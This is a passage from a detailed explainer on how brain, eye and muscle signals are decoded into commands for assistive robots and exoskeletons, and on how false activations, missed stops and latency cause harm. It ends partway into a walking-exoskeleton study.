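# Human control of assistive robots: how brain, eye and gesture signals become commands, and how delay and misclassification cause harm

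## How a signal from the body becomes a robot's movement

Assistive robots are machines that move for a disabled person or move part of that person's body. They include exoskeletons for the hand, arm or legs, robot arms mounted on wheelchairs, powered prostheses, and wheelchairs that partly steer themselves. Most users control powered devices by hand, with a joystick or buttons. For people who cannot, engineers have built systems that read electrical activity from the brain or muscles, track the eyes, or film the body. A program called a decoder then estimates from these signals what the person wants the robot to do. A system that uses brain activity is called a brain-computer interface (BCI).

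The signals are noisy, so the decoder's output is always an estimate of what the user intends. Waiting for more of the signal makes the estimate more accurate but delays the robot's movement. An error that would type the wrong letter in a typing program can make a robot arm move in a way the user didn't intend.

### Who uses these robots

Many of the users have a spinal cord injury. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Spinal cord injury* reports that over 15 million people live with one. Rupp (2014), in *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces*, estimated that about 55% of them are tetraplegic, with paralysis in the arms as well as the legs. How much movement a person keeps depends on where the damage lies. Damage at the fifth segment of the neck typically impairs the fingers. Damage one segment higher usually limits the whole hand and the bending of the elbow.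 About 8% of patients have damage higher still and lose the use of the shoulder, elbow and hand.

Other users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles and can end in complete paralysis. *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* gives its prevalence as 4.1 to 10.5 per 100,000 people. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fosbrooke, Riguzzi and Raab, 2025) also lists users with multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. Rehabilitation exoskeletons mostly serve people recovering from a stroke. People want the machines for fairly ordinary tasks. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, 89% of 85 people with ALS who were due to get a robot arm gave priority to handling objects and 86% to serving drinks.

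A joystick does work for some of them, since the chin can push one. A Swiss home trial that Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, describe lets users command a wheelchair-mounted arm by touch screen, voice, or hand or chin joystick. There are also breath-operated switches and eye trackers. But Rupp notes that people with very high injuries, especially those on a ventilator, have few such inputs to choose from, and that these may not work well for long stretches. In an older survey, Fehr, Langbein and Skaar, in *Adequacy of power wheelchair control interfaces for persons with severe disabilities*, found that 85% of responding clinicians saw patients every year who could not use a power wheelchair because they lacked the motor skills, strength or eyesight. (Their own conclusion was that these patients needed wheelchairs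 that navigate under supervision more than they needed another way to steer.)

### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a very large number of brain cells, blurred by the skull. According to *Non-invasive control interfaces for intention detection in active movement-assistive devices* (Lobo-Prat, Kooren and colleagues, 2014), the resulting signal carries little information per minute, has poor spatial detail, and shifts with whatever else the brain is doing. A common way to send a command through EEG is motor imagery, in which the user imagines a movement without making it. This weakens two rhythms over the motor cortex, at roughly 8–13 and 13–30 cycles per second. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that imagining a right-hand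 movement weakens them mainly on the left side of the head, and vice versa, so a decoder can tell the two apart.

Motor imagery takes practice. In figures that Rupp collected, only 6% of people reached 90% accuracy without training when choosing between two imagined movements. The share was 87% with lights that flicker at different rates, where activity in the brain's visual area matches the rate of the light the person attends to. However, the user has to keep looking at flickering lights.

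Electrooculography (EOG) uses electrodes on the skin around the eyes. The eyeball has a small, steady voltage between its front and back, so a sideways glance clearly changes the voltage the electrodes measure. An eye camera shines near-infrared light on the cornea and computes the direction of gaze from the reflection. EOG detects a single deliberate eye movement well, but the camera is better for finding which object someone is looking at.

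Electromyography (EMG) records a muscle's electrical activity through the skin. Lobo-Prat and colleagues compare the muscle to an amplifier for the faint nerve signal that drives it. Most active prostheses are controlled by EMG, which requires a muscle that still responds to nerve signals. Many patients have trouble repeating the same isolated contraction, and the skin slides under the electrode. Ordinary video requires no contact with the body, and software can locate the joints of a hand in every frame, but the user must be able to make a visible movement.

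Implanted electrodes sit on the surface of the brain or inside it, so the skull doesn't interfere with the signal. Arrays of fine needles can record single nerve cells, while flat grids on the surface record small populations of cells. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with ALS who has 128 surface electrodes and whose decoder ran for 90 days without retraining. Implanting electrodes requires brain surgery, and Mao and colleagues warn that the body's reaction to needle arrays can make the signal fade.

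### One command, from scalp to motor

*Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes every step from brain signal to movement in an arm exoskeleton. Eight healthy adults sat strapped into the machine. They imagined moving their right arm to start a reach, then imagined halting it to stop near a target.

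Sixty scalp electrodes recorded the signal. The computer analyzed the latest second of it, called the window, and updated the window every 62.5 milliseconds, so the decoder produced sixteen results a second. A filter removed frequencies outside 8–30 cycles per second. The computer then calculated the features, which are the properties of the signal that the decoder uses. Here, the features were a table of how strongly the signals from each pair of electrodes rose and fell together.

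An earlier calibration session had given each person a typical table for "start" and another for "rest". The decoder measured the distance *d* from the new table to each of these and turned the two distances into a probability:

p(start) = exp(−α·d_start) / [exp(−α·d_start) + exp(−α·d_rest)]

p rises toward 1 as the new table gets closer to "start", and α sets how steeply. The probability fluctuates from one window to the next, so the program combined each new value with the running average of the earlier ones.

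Then came the confirmation rule, the condition a signal must meet before the robot acts. The smoothed probability had to cross a threshold chosen for that person and stay above it for a quarter of a second. When it did, the software set a switch, *g*, from 0 to 1. The robot's planner already held a path to the target, and the motors received

torque = (support for the arm and robot) + (shoulder coordination) + g × (push along the path)

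Only the last term depends on the brain signal. When g returns to 0, the push stops but the support remains, so the arm halts where it is and does not drop. Once the reach had begun, a second decoder took over and distinguished "stop" from "keep going".

On average, the start command succeeded in 61.5% of trials and the stop command in 64.5% of the reaches that had begun. When the stop command failed, the exoskeleton finished its five-second path into a target that the experimenters had made of foam for that reason.

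### Three kinds of error

A false activation occurs when the robot starts to move although the user intended no command. A wrong command occurs when the robot does something other than what the user intended, and a missed command occurs when it does nothing in response to an intended command.

Published success rates often cover only some of these. Mitra and colleagues prompted the user to start in every trial, so their 61.5% success rate reflects missed commands but not how often the exoskeleton would have started while its wearer was resting. Their count of successful stops could also include stops that came before the user intended them, because the user chose when to stop and any stop within six seconds counted as a success.

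Studies also use different denominators for false activation rates. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation*, report a false activation rate of 8.3% while calibrating an EEG-controlled robot arm. In a later test, they count unintended activations as a share of all decisions, rather than as a share of resting windows or a number per hour. It's worth checking the denominators before comparing two such percentages.

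All three errors depend on where the designer sets the threshold. A higher threshold requires stronger evidence, so fewer resting windows cause false activations, but fewer real commands pass too. *Estimating cognitive load during self-regulation of brain activity and neurofeedback* shows the rates of false activations and accepted commands both falling as the threshold on an EEG rhythm rises.

Candrea and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a working system. Their participant, the man with the surface grids, attempted a brief grasp to produce a "click" that picked letters on a screen. Every 100 milliseconds the decoder classified his brain signals as grasp or rest. When the system required all of the last seven classifications to be grasp, it detected 94.9% of his clicks and made 1.74 false ones an hour. When it required only four of the seven, it detected 97.8% and made 6.03 false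 ones an hour. False clicks more than tripled, while the gain in detection was small enough that chance could explain it (P = 0.057). According to the preprint of the same study, the participant had asked for the looser setting because he preferred the extra sensitivity. That is a sensible preference in a spelling program, where a false click may only enter a wrong letter. He might have chosen differently if a false click could make a robot spill hot tea.

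The right threshold also differs between starting and stopping. A designer can make stopping easy because a false stop wastes only a few seconds, whereas the arm keeps moving if the system misses a stop command. Some systems use a separate signal for stopping, such as an eye movement that cancels a motion under way.

A confidence threshold cannot make a decoder reliable if its confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is correct. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) tested four EEG decoders that were 50–60% accurate on validation data but 27–46% accurate on test data, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. With the threshold tuned for safety, the better of two decoders reached a safety rate of 62.4%, and the safety layer intervened 82.3% of the time.

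### Long hours of wanting nothing

In synchronous control, the system sets the timing by presenting a cue. The user responds, and the decoder only has to identify which response it was. *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems* states that this approach assumes the user is always trying to select something. That assumption holds in a laboratory trial but fails at home, where the user may be watching television while wearing the electrode cap.

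Asynchronous control lets the user issue a command at any moment, so the decoder must also recognise when the user is not issuing one. Rupp calls this the zero-class problem and lists it as one of the main limits on practical BCIs. The exoskeleton of Mitra and colleagues was partly asynchronous, since a green light cued the start but the user chose when to stop.

Even an accurate decoder can produce mostly false detections, because it makes many decisions and the user seldom intends a command. Suppose a decoder makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and is right on 99% of the windows in which the user is resting. The remaining 1% would produce about 360 false detections an hour. If the user gave 20 commands in that hour and the decoder detected them all, only about one detection in nineteen would be genuine. To reduce false detections to one an hour, the decoder could be wrong on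 only one resting window in 36,000.

In practice, the 360 errors an hour would probably come in clusters. Neighbouring windows share most of their data (fifteen sixteenths in the exoskeleton above), so one twitch of the jaw can cause a run of errors. The user would then feel fewer but longer interruptions. Clustering also weakens the obvious remedy of requiring several consecutive windows to agree. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would cut 360 errors an hour to 3.6, but the reduction is much smaller when windows overlap.

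False clicks can be very rare. Candrea and colleagues' strict setting, also at ten decisions a second, works out at about one false click per 20,000 decisions. But that system used electrodes on the brain, a vote, and a one-second lock-out after each click, and the man was spelling at the time. There is less evidence for scalp signals. One of the better results in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* is a false positive rate of 1.25%, from a robot arm that combined EEG with EOG. The review calls for studies of how such errors add up over hours or days of use.

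### Where the time goes

Latency, the delay between intention and movement, has several parts, and computing is often the smallest. In *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface*, Tscherniak, Thiemann and colleagues (2026) timed an EEG system they had built for a tetraplegic competitor at the Cybathlon, a contest for users of assistive technology. Computing took 117 milliseconds. The filter that cleans the signal added 500, and the window of signal it analyzed added another 1,000, for a total of 1,617. Since the system needed several results before it acted, the realistic delay was between 1.5 and 3 seconds. They cite a recommended limit of 250 milliseconds for a system that the user corrects while it runs.

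The window adds so much delay because, just after a user begins to imagine a movement, a one-second window still holds mostly rest, and the new pattern takes time to fill it. A shorter window lets the decoder react sooner but gives it less data. Faster processors would barely help, since processing can already be fast. *Dendrite* (2026), a software package for BCI research, delivered a brain-rhythm measurement to an outside program in a median of 13 milliseconds. Data transfer can take longer. In *Design-development of an at-home modular brain–computer interface (BCI) platform*, an implant that drove a powered glove needed about 400 milliseconds per command, and getting the data out of the implant took 393 of those.

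The system then confirms the command by collecting ten agreeing votes, which takes a second at 100 milliseconds per vote. In one session with this rule, Candrea and colleagues' participant had no false clicks and waited a median of 1.23 seconds from the start of his attempted grasp to the click. After confirmation, the robot still has to plan and move.

The last part of the chain is the user, who must notice when the robot does the wrong thing and decide to stop it. The stop command then goes through the whole chain again. An arm moving at a gentle 10 centimetres a second travels 16 centimetres in 1.6 seconds, and it moves further while the user reacts.

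Some evidence suggests that delay hurts performance. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a man with a brain implant drove in three settings with average lags of 200, 750 and 1,333 milliseconds, and his scores fell as the lag increased (a correlation of −0.95). However, the shortest lag was in a simulator and the two longer ones were in a real vehicle driven remotely, so the settings differed in more than delay.

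### Steering, or choosing a goal

A user can command each movement (left, a bit further, down, close the hand) or pick a goal and let the robot work out the movements. Picking a goal requires much less decoding. People used Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, which combined EEG with EOG, to reach for a drink, either by commanding it directly or by sharing control with its cameras and planner. Sharing control cut the commands per task from 28.9 to 9.4 and erroneous commands from 2.25 to 0.35.

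*User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System* describes a typical sequence for choosing a goal. The user looks at an object for two seconds, and a menu of actions appears above it. The user then imagines the movement assigned to one action until the decoder has made five matching predictions. The display shows the chosen action, and the robot moves only if the user accepts it. A wrong guess caught at this step delays the user by a few seconds but does not move the robot.

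Turning a signal into a movement is slow. In Wang and colleagues' grasping system, a full cycle took 39.9 seconds: 15.2 to select and confirm the object, 9.4 to plan and 15.3 for the arm to move. Everything after the confirmation ran automatically, so one misread "yes" would set off about 25 seconds of planning and movement toward the wrong object. The system succeeded in 35 of 36 grasps, and the one failure came from a misread brain signal. However, the tests involved three healthy users and relied on printed markers on the objects to guide the camera.

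### Kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is contact injury, in which the robot hits, squeezes or overstretches part of a body. This can happen without brain control. *The case for active safety for power wheelchair users*, by Henzel, Mitchell and colleagues, describes leg and foot injuries from ordinary power wheelchairs among people with spinal cord injury. Spinal cord injury often removes sensation along with movement, so the person may not feel the contact and would then have no reason to give a stop command.

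Smaller mistakes cause spills and drops. In one Cybathlon task, the competitor uses a virtual robot arm to hold a cup under an ice machine, and a misread signal tips the ice out. Tscherniak and colleagues point out that errors of this size can be ignored in a game but usually not with hardware. Either kind of mistake becomes worse if the robot fails to stop. In the exoskeleton experiment, a foam target caught the movement that failed to stop, but a kitchen has no such protection.

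Some harm occurs without an accident. In Wang and colleagues' study, users rated both mental demand and effort at 81.7 out of 100, and their fatigue rose from 0 to 6.3 over twelve grasps, even with a ten-minute rest after every three. Their frustration was fairly low, at 33.3, perhaps because the robot nearly always did what they wanted. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) names help that arrives too early as a cause of errors and frustration. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues expect users to lose trust in a machine that behaves unpredictably or often overrides them without a clear reason.

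People who lose trust in a device can stop using it, which won't appear in injury reports. The best evidence on abandonment comes from powered arm prostheses, which have been on the market far longer than brain-controlled robots. *Upper limb prostheses*, a review, finds that users still reject expensive models at high rates after a decade of technical progress. Developers had focused largely on extra joints and more sophisticated control, while users cared more about comfort, ease of use and reliability.

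## A hand exoskeleton closed by brain signals and stopped by an eye movement

In the arm exoskeleton that Mitra and colleagues tested, users started and stopped the device by imagining movement, and the stop command failed in about a third of the reaches. Researchers in Tübingen and Pisa had earlier used an eye movement as the stop signal. Their exoskeleton closes the wearer's hand when the wearer imagines grasping, and opens it again when the wearer glances fully to the left or right. Researchers use the term "veto" for a signal like this, which interrupts a movement already under way.

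Eye movements work well as a stop signal because many people with a spinal cord injury or a stroke can still make them, and EOG detects a deliberate glance much more reliably than EEG detects an imagined grasp. Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, still use a brain signal to close the hand because they consider imagining a grasp more natural than looking sideways. They also cite evidence that repeated brain control of an exoskeleton can help the nervous system recover.

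### From imagined grasp to closed hand

Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) describe an early version in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*. Five scalp electrodes sit over and around the part of the brain that moves the right hand, with two more beside the eyes. During calibration, the wearer alternately rests and imagines grasping. The software finds the frequency between 8 and 15 cycles per second at which the brain rhythm weakens most during the imagined grasps.

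For a later version, Nann and colleagues express the weakening as a percentage:

change = (P − R) / R × 100%

P is the rhythm's current power, and R is its average power over a calibration run. If R is 10 units and P drops to 6, the change is −40%. The hand closes when the drop passes a threshold, which Witkowski and colleagues set at two standard deviations from the resting level. A standard deviation measures how far a signal typically strays from its average.

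The software makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, and the motors keep closing the hand while the rhythm stays weak enough. A full closing takes 43 positive decisions, so each one moves the hand by a little over 2% of its range. The hand moves after a single positive decision, whereas the walking exoskeleton in the next section waits for several decisions in a row to agree. Transmission and processing delay the movement by about 125 milliseconds.

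The eye signal has its own threshold, somewhat below the voltage of a full sideways glance, so small eye movements don't cross it. When a glance does, the exoskeleton stops the grasp and reopens fully, which takes a second.

### A test with twelve volunteers

Witkowski and colleagues tried the system on 12 healthy volunteers who had never used a BCI. Each person used it with EEG alone and with the eye veto added, for about six minutes each. In each condition, a screen showed 24 green squares ("close the hand") and 24 red squares ("keep it still") in random order. Each square stayed up for five seconds, and the researchers set the motor speed so that the hand could close fully in that time. They used electrodes over the hand and forearm muscles to check that nobody was moving the hand themselves.

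The researchers counted a safety violation whenever the hand closed by more than 25% while a red square was shown. They assumed that most everyday objects are narrower than three quarters of the open hand, so a hand that stopped within the first quarter of its travel would not yet press on them.

| | EEG alone | EEG with eye veto |
|---|---|---|
| Average closing on green squares | 63.6% | 60.8% |
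| Average closing on red squares | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| Red squares with a safety violation | 45.9% | 10.1% |
| Largest reported closing on a red square | 62% | 28% |

The veto removed more than three quarters of the violations. Intended closing fell by only three percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.301).

With EEG alone, the hand closed even when people wanted it still, on average more than half as far as when they wanted it to close. More than a third of decisions during rest passed the threshold, which was set two standard deviations from the resting average. If the resting signal had followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would have passed. Brain signals drift after calibration, and people may rest differently when they are watching a robot on their own hand and trying not to think about grasping.

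Most of the improvement seems to have come from the eye signal rather than a steadier brain signal. In the pauses between squares, the rate of false detections fell only from 28.7% to 22.8% when the researchers added the eye signal as a veto. Participants used it often, in 60.9% of trials on average. Even so, all 12 found EEG alone harder to control, and four said its unintended movements had caused some dissatisfaction and frustration over time.

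The paper seems to contradict itself on how often the veto failed. Twelve people saw 24 red squares each, or 288 in total, so a violation rate of 10.1% means the hand closed past the 25% limit about 29 times. Yet according to the caption of the main graph, this happened "only once" with the veto. The most likely explanation is that the graph shows averages. Its caption describes closing movements "averaged across all participants", so each point may combine the 12 people's results for one square. Only one of these averages could exceed the limit even if 29 individual movements did. If so, the 28% maximum may also be an average, and at least one person's hand may have closed further.

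It remains unclear why Witkowski and colleagues give a spread of only ±0.3 percentage points around the 10.1%, since with 24 red squares per person, a single extra violation would shift a person's rate by about four points. The 10% figure is still the better one to use, because it appears to count individual movements and is the less flattering of the two.

### Eating and drinking outside the laboratory

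Surjo Soekadar and colleagues then gave the system to six people with quadriplegia (tetraplegia), according to the University of Tübingen's *Neurorobotic hand exoskeleton restores grasp function to quadriplegics* (2016). The hardware was wireless and fitted into a wheelchair, so the users could move around freely. They ate and drank independently in a restaurant. Grebey's *Hand Exoskeleton Allows Paraplegic Individuals to Eat, Drink* adds that they needed less than ten minutes to get used to the system. They also signed a document and ate chips, and afterwards called the exoskeleton reliable, practical and comfortable.

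*Data from* (2017), the summary that accompanies the study's data, describes this as "full restoration" of independent activities such as eating and drinking. The restaurant test was harder than the one with coloured squares because the users chose when to grasp and a restaurant is a bad place to record EEG. It tells us less about safety, because the summary and the university's statement report what six people managed to do but give no rate of unintended closings to compare with the 10% from the laboratory. The university notes that the system still needs large clinical trials.

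Later work has tested the same controls on more people. Angerhöfer, Vermehren and colleagues (2023), in *The Berlin Bimanual Test for Tetraplegia (BeBiTT)*, fitted a hand exoskeleton to ten people with tetraplegia and gave them nine two-handed tasks, such as opening a water bottle, cutting putty with a knife and fork, and closing a zip. They scored significantly higher with the exoskeleton than without it, and nobody reported an adverse event. However, participants had no time limit and could repeat a task to improve their score, so a hand that closed at the wrong moment might not have lowered their scores. Another four people took the test only without the exoskeleton, for reasons that included arthritic pain, an upcoming hand operation, a hand that didn't fit the device, and scepticism about brain-controlled technology. *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)*, from December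 2025, describes the same arrangement for people who have had a stroke.

### Adding the arm

A hand exoskeleton is enough for someone who can still bring their hand to a cup. For people who can't, Crea, Nann and colleagues added motors at the shoulder, elbow and wrist (*Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG … whole-arm exoskeleton control*, 2018). Seven healthy men each used this exoskeleton to drink from a cup 20 times.

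A glance to the right sends the arm to the cup, whose position a camera tracks. The user then imagines closing the hand, and the fingers grasp the cup. The arm then lifts it to the mouth without a further command. Another glance to the right puts the cup back, and the user imagines opening the hand to release it. A glance to the left at any point resets the system.

On average, the system registered eye commands 1.49 seconds after the prompt and brain commands after 2.75 seconds. The gap was wider for slow responses. Three quarters of the eye commands registered within 1.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for the same share of brain commands.

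The eye commands were also more accurate. In trials at the end of calibration, the EEG signal crossed its threshold in 64.7% of the decision blocks in which the men imagined a movement and 17.0% of those in which they rested. The EOG signal crossed its threshold in 94.3% of cases when the men were told to look sideways and 5.7% when they were not. The false alarm rates are not strictly comparable, because the EEG rate is based on short blocks of signal and the EOG rate on whole responses. The EEG false alarm rate varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points, larger than the average.

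The fixed sequence gives some protection against false activations, since a brain signal can only have an effect when a hand movement comes next. But a false activation at the cup can have larger consequences than one in the hand exoskeleton, because if the fingers complete their grasp, the arm then carries the cup to the user's face.

Crea and colleagues conclude that any brain-controlled device will need a veto, because no existing decoder is reliable enough to rule out false activations. But they did not test how well their own veto worked. As evidence of safety, they report that none of the seven men reported discomfort or side effects.

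In *Hybrid brain/neural interface and autonomous vision-guided whole-arm exoskeleton control*, Catalán, Trigili and colleagues (2023) tested a newer version with ten people who had conditions such as stroke, brain injury and spinal cord injury. The participants also used the same signals to control a separate robot arm. Three quarters of successful starts came within 3 seconds with the exoskeleton and within 5 seconds with the robot arm. The researchers don't consider that difference conclusive because the participants were few and varied. One woman left the experiment because of fatigue.

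### How far the hand travels before it stops

Nann and colleagues measured the veto directly. Eight healthy people and four men with tetraplegia controlled a left and a right hand exoskeleton, shown only as pictures on a screen. A glance of less than a second stopped or opened a hand, and a longer one switched control to the other hand. Sometimes the participants saw an instruction on the screen to stop a closing hand as fast as they could.

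Healthy participants took 0.92 seconds on average to stop the exoskeleton with an eye movement, and the men with tetraplegia took 0.78. To avoid overtaxing the men, the researchers tested their stops in a separate run without brain control. The men therefore had less to think about, so their shorter time doesn't show that they were quicker.

The virtual hands closed fully in two seconds, and the researchers considered the system safe if a person could always stop them before then. One of the men with tetraplegia took an average of 1.47 seconds to stop them, with a standard deviation of 1.24, and in some trials he needed more than two. Nann and colleagues suspect that either his threshold was badly set or he wasn't paying attention. He was the only one of the four who said he would not want to use the system in real life.

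The table uses these times to estimate the stopping distance for a hand that takes five seconds to close, as in the experiment by Witkowski and colleagues, and for one that takes two seconds. It is only an illustration because it combines different devices and people.

| Time to stop | Closing at 20% a second | Closing at 50% a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 s (average, tetraplegia) | 16% | 39% |
| 0.92 s (average, healthy) | 18% | 46% |
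| 1.47 s (average, slowest man with tetraplegia) | 29% | 74% |
| 2.00 s | 40% | 100% |

At a closing speed of 20% a second, the hand closes by 18% during an average stop of 0.92 seconds. This is within the 25% limit, with about a third of a second to spare. The slowest man would exceed the limit on an average attempt. On the faster hand everyone would exceed it, so the veto's safety depends on the closing speed. Slowing the motors gives the user more time to stop the hand, but it also makes every intended grasp take longer.

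In real use, the distances would probably be longer, because Nann and colleagues timed the stop from when an instruction appeared on the screen. When a hand starts to close by mistake, there is no instruction, and the wearer first has to notice the movement.

### What the veto depends on

A person can only stop a movement they are aware of. In the experiment by Witkowski and colleagues, participants were looking at the hand, and a red square reminded them to keep it still. Someone talking over dinner has no such reminder and may be looking elsewhere. A wearer who can't feel their fingers has to see the unintended movement, and the eye movement used to stop it then takes their eyes off the hand while it is still moving.

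The user must also be able to move their eyes on demand. Witkowski and colleagues expected that attention span, alertness and cognitive capacity would affect how well the veto works for patients, and left the question to later studies. A person who loses control of their eyes or is exhausted loses the safeguard but may still produce brain signals that close the hand. An emergency stop button could serve as a backup, but pressing it takes a working hand, so a carer may have to do it.

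The user can also trigger the veto by accident, for instance by looking sideways when somebody beside them starts to speak. If they make a large glance while holding a cup, the exoskeleton opens and the cup falls. Opening is the right response when the hand is squeezing something it shouldn't, but with a full cup of tea it would be safer to stop and hold still, as the arm exoskeleton of Mitra and colleagues does when it receives a stop command.

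Even with these weaknesses, a glance looks like a better stop command than an imagined movement. Crea and colleagues' EOG detector picked up 94.3% of instructed glances, while Mitra and colleagues' participants stopped only 64.5% of their reaches by EEG, although the two tests were different.

### Detecting the brain's response to an error

Some researchers want to stop the robot without any deliberate action from the user. When a person sees or feels a machine make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic wave called an error-related potential, which EEG can pick up. A second decoder could detect this wave and halt the robot.

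Pan, Zander and Klug (2024), in *Advancing passive BCIs*, tested this on an arm orthosis, a motorized brace that bends and straightens the elbow. They trained their decoder on recordings that Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2024) collected from eight healthy people for *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors*. During some movements, the orthosis reversed direction for 250 milliseconds, and the wearer squeezed a ball on noticing it.

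Three months later, one of the eight returned for a live test of 120 movements, 20 of them with an error. The decoder detected 12 of the 20 errors and raised two false alarms (1.7% of all movements). It had detected 93.5% of errors in the same person's earlier recordings. The researchers attribute part of the drop to changes in the brain signal over the three months, and they had also set a strict threshold to keep false alarms rare. The decoder detected six of ten errors in each half of the test, although the person squeezed the ball in only one half, which suggests that it was detecting a response to the error and not the preparation of a hand movement.

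The decoder detected errors about 0.75 to 0.8 seconds after they occurred, because it needed nearly all of that time to collect enough signal. By then, the orthosis had been moving correctly again for half a second. In the original recordings, people squeezed the ball after 0.75 seconds on average, so the automatic method was no faster than a deliberate response. It was also less reliable than the glances.

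*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes a larger experiment in which 15 people steered a robot arm with their right hand. In 30% of the trials, the researchers cut off participants' control of the arm at an unexpected moment and restored it if the decoder detected the brain's response. The decoder achieved a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8%.

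The usefulness of such a detector depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5 movements out of 100 and these rates apply to each movement. A detector like that of Lopes-Dias and colleagues would catch three or four of the five mistakes and interrupt 12 or 13 correct movements. With the stricter threshold of Pan and colleagues, it would catch three mistakes and interrupt one or two correct movements. The user would probably find the stricter threshold less annoying, but would still need another way to stop the remaining mistakes.

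The method may work less well for the people who need it. *Feel Your Reach*, a 2022 overview of work by a research group in Graz, describes a live test with eight people who had a spinal cord injury and eight who did not. The average error response was weaker in the injured group, and its shape varied more from person to person. In both groups, participants with a clear response got results above chance. As late as 2019, Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues wrote in *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* that nobody had systematically examined these signals in people with such injuries before. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, studied 43 people with cerebral palsy, a stroke or an amputation, but analyzed the recordings only afterwards.

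Crea and colleagues give a more basic reason why a brain-based veto comes late. People can change or cancel their own movements even less than 200 milliseconds before the muscles contract. The brain's response to an error usually appears about 300 milliseconds after the person detects the error, and a decoder then has to recognise it. The veto can therefore cut a wrong movement short but cannot prevent it from starting. The eye-movement veto has the same limit, and both work only if the user notices the mistake.

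*A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (Nassour, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft glove built for a man with ALS who could barely move his right hand. A weak muscle signal from his forearm triggers a grasp as early as possible. A second program then checks a longer stretch of the signal and stops the glove within 500 milliseconds of the trigger if it finds no real attempt to grasp. On test recordings from the man, this reduced the false activation rate during rest from 5.4% to 0.4% without cancelling any intended grasp.

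The man had asked for a sensitive trigger because, like the participant in Candrea and colleagues' study who preferred the looser click setting, he cared more about the device responding when he wanted it to than about preventing every accidental movement. The second check let him keep that sensitivity. At 20% a second, a hand would close by 10% in half a second, about half as far as with an average glance. The same check would be harder with EEG, because the decoder may need at least another second of signal to tell a real command from a false one, and by then the user could have looked away to stop the hand.

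## A walking exoskeleton that waits for five agreeing readings

The hand exoskeleton of Witkowski and colleagues moved after a single positive decision, and its wearer could undo a mistaken grasp with a glance. A mistaken step is harder to undo, because the wearer of a walking exoskeleton is standing, often with weak legs and poor balance, and can fall if a leg swings forward unexpectedly. (The section on robots used at home covers the injuries on record.) López-Larraz, Trincado-Alonso and colleagues (2016), in *Control of an Ambulatory Exoskeleton with a Brain–Machine Interface*, therefore required five consecutive windows of EEG to agree before a step could start. They also counted how often the decoder met this requirement while people were resting, and found that the rule gave much less protection against unintended steps than simple probability would suggest.

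### Four patients between parallel bars

Three healthy men tried the system first, then four patients at a spinal injury hospital in Toledo, Spain. The patients were 21 to 49 years old and had incomplete injuries, which leave some nerve fibres intact. They could already walk short distances with braces and a walker or crutches, but the fastest reached only 0.29 metres a second. The exoskeleton was meant to retrain their walking. If the leg moves just as the patient tries to move it, the surviving nerve pathways may grow stronger.

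The exoskeleton had motors at the hips, knees and ankles but did not keep its wearer balanced. The patients held on to parallel bars because crutches had given them too little support and they had found a walker hard to move along. Whenever the exoskeleton stood still, its joints locked and supported some of the patient's weight.

Each trial began with five seconds of rest. A low tone then marked the start of three seconds of preparation, and a high tone was the cue for the patient to try to move the right leg. If the decoder detected the attempt within three seconds, the exoskeleton took one step with each leg, taking six seconds in total. The patient had no command for interrupting the steps.

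The study used two safeguards besides the five-window rule. The controller ignored every trigger outside the three seconds after the high tone. An experimenter also had to press a button in each trial, after checking the position of the patient's feet and asking whether the patient was ready. López-Larraz and colleagues compare this to a dead man's switch.

### Detecting an attempted step

The decoder used 32 scalp electrodes and a one-second window that it updated every 62.5 milliseconds, the same timing as in Mitra and colleagues' arm exoskeleton. It used two signs to detect an attempted movement. One was a weakening of brain rhythms, here between 7 and 25 cycles per second. The other was the movement-related cortical potential, a slow dip in voltage that is lowest at about the time the muscles become active.

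To calibrate the decoder, each person made 60 to 80 attempts to step while the joints stayed locked. The software calculated 1,192 features for every window and kept the 30 that best separated attempts from rest. It then classified each new window as an attempt or rest, and five attempt classifications in a row produced a trigger. The fifth came four updates after the first, so the rule added 4 × 62.5 = 250 milliseconds of delay.

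The patients probably didn't notice this delay. The exoskeleton started moving an average of 1.35 seconds after the high tone, and the slow dip in their brain signals reached its lowest point after 1.37 seconds. The exoskeleton therefore moved at about the moment their muscles would have. But individual trials varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.71 seconds.

### Successful starts and false ones

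The healthy men started the exoskeleton in 84.4% of trials. The table shows the patients' results, excluding two sessions that ended after a few trials because of a technical fault and a lack of time.

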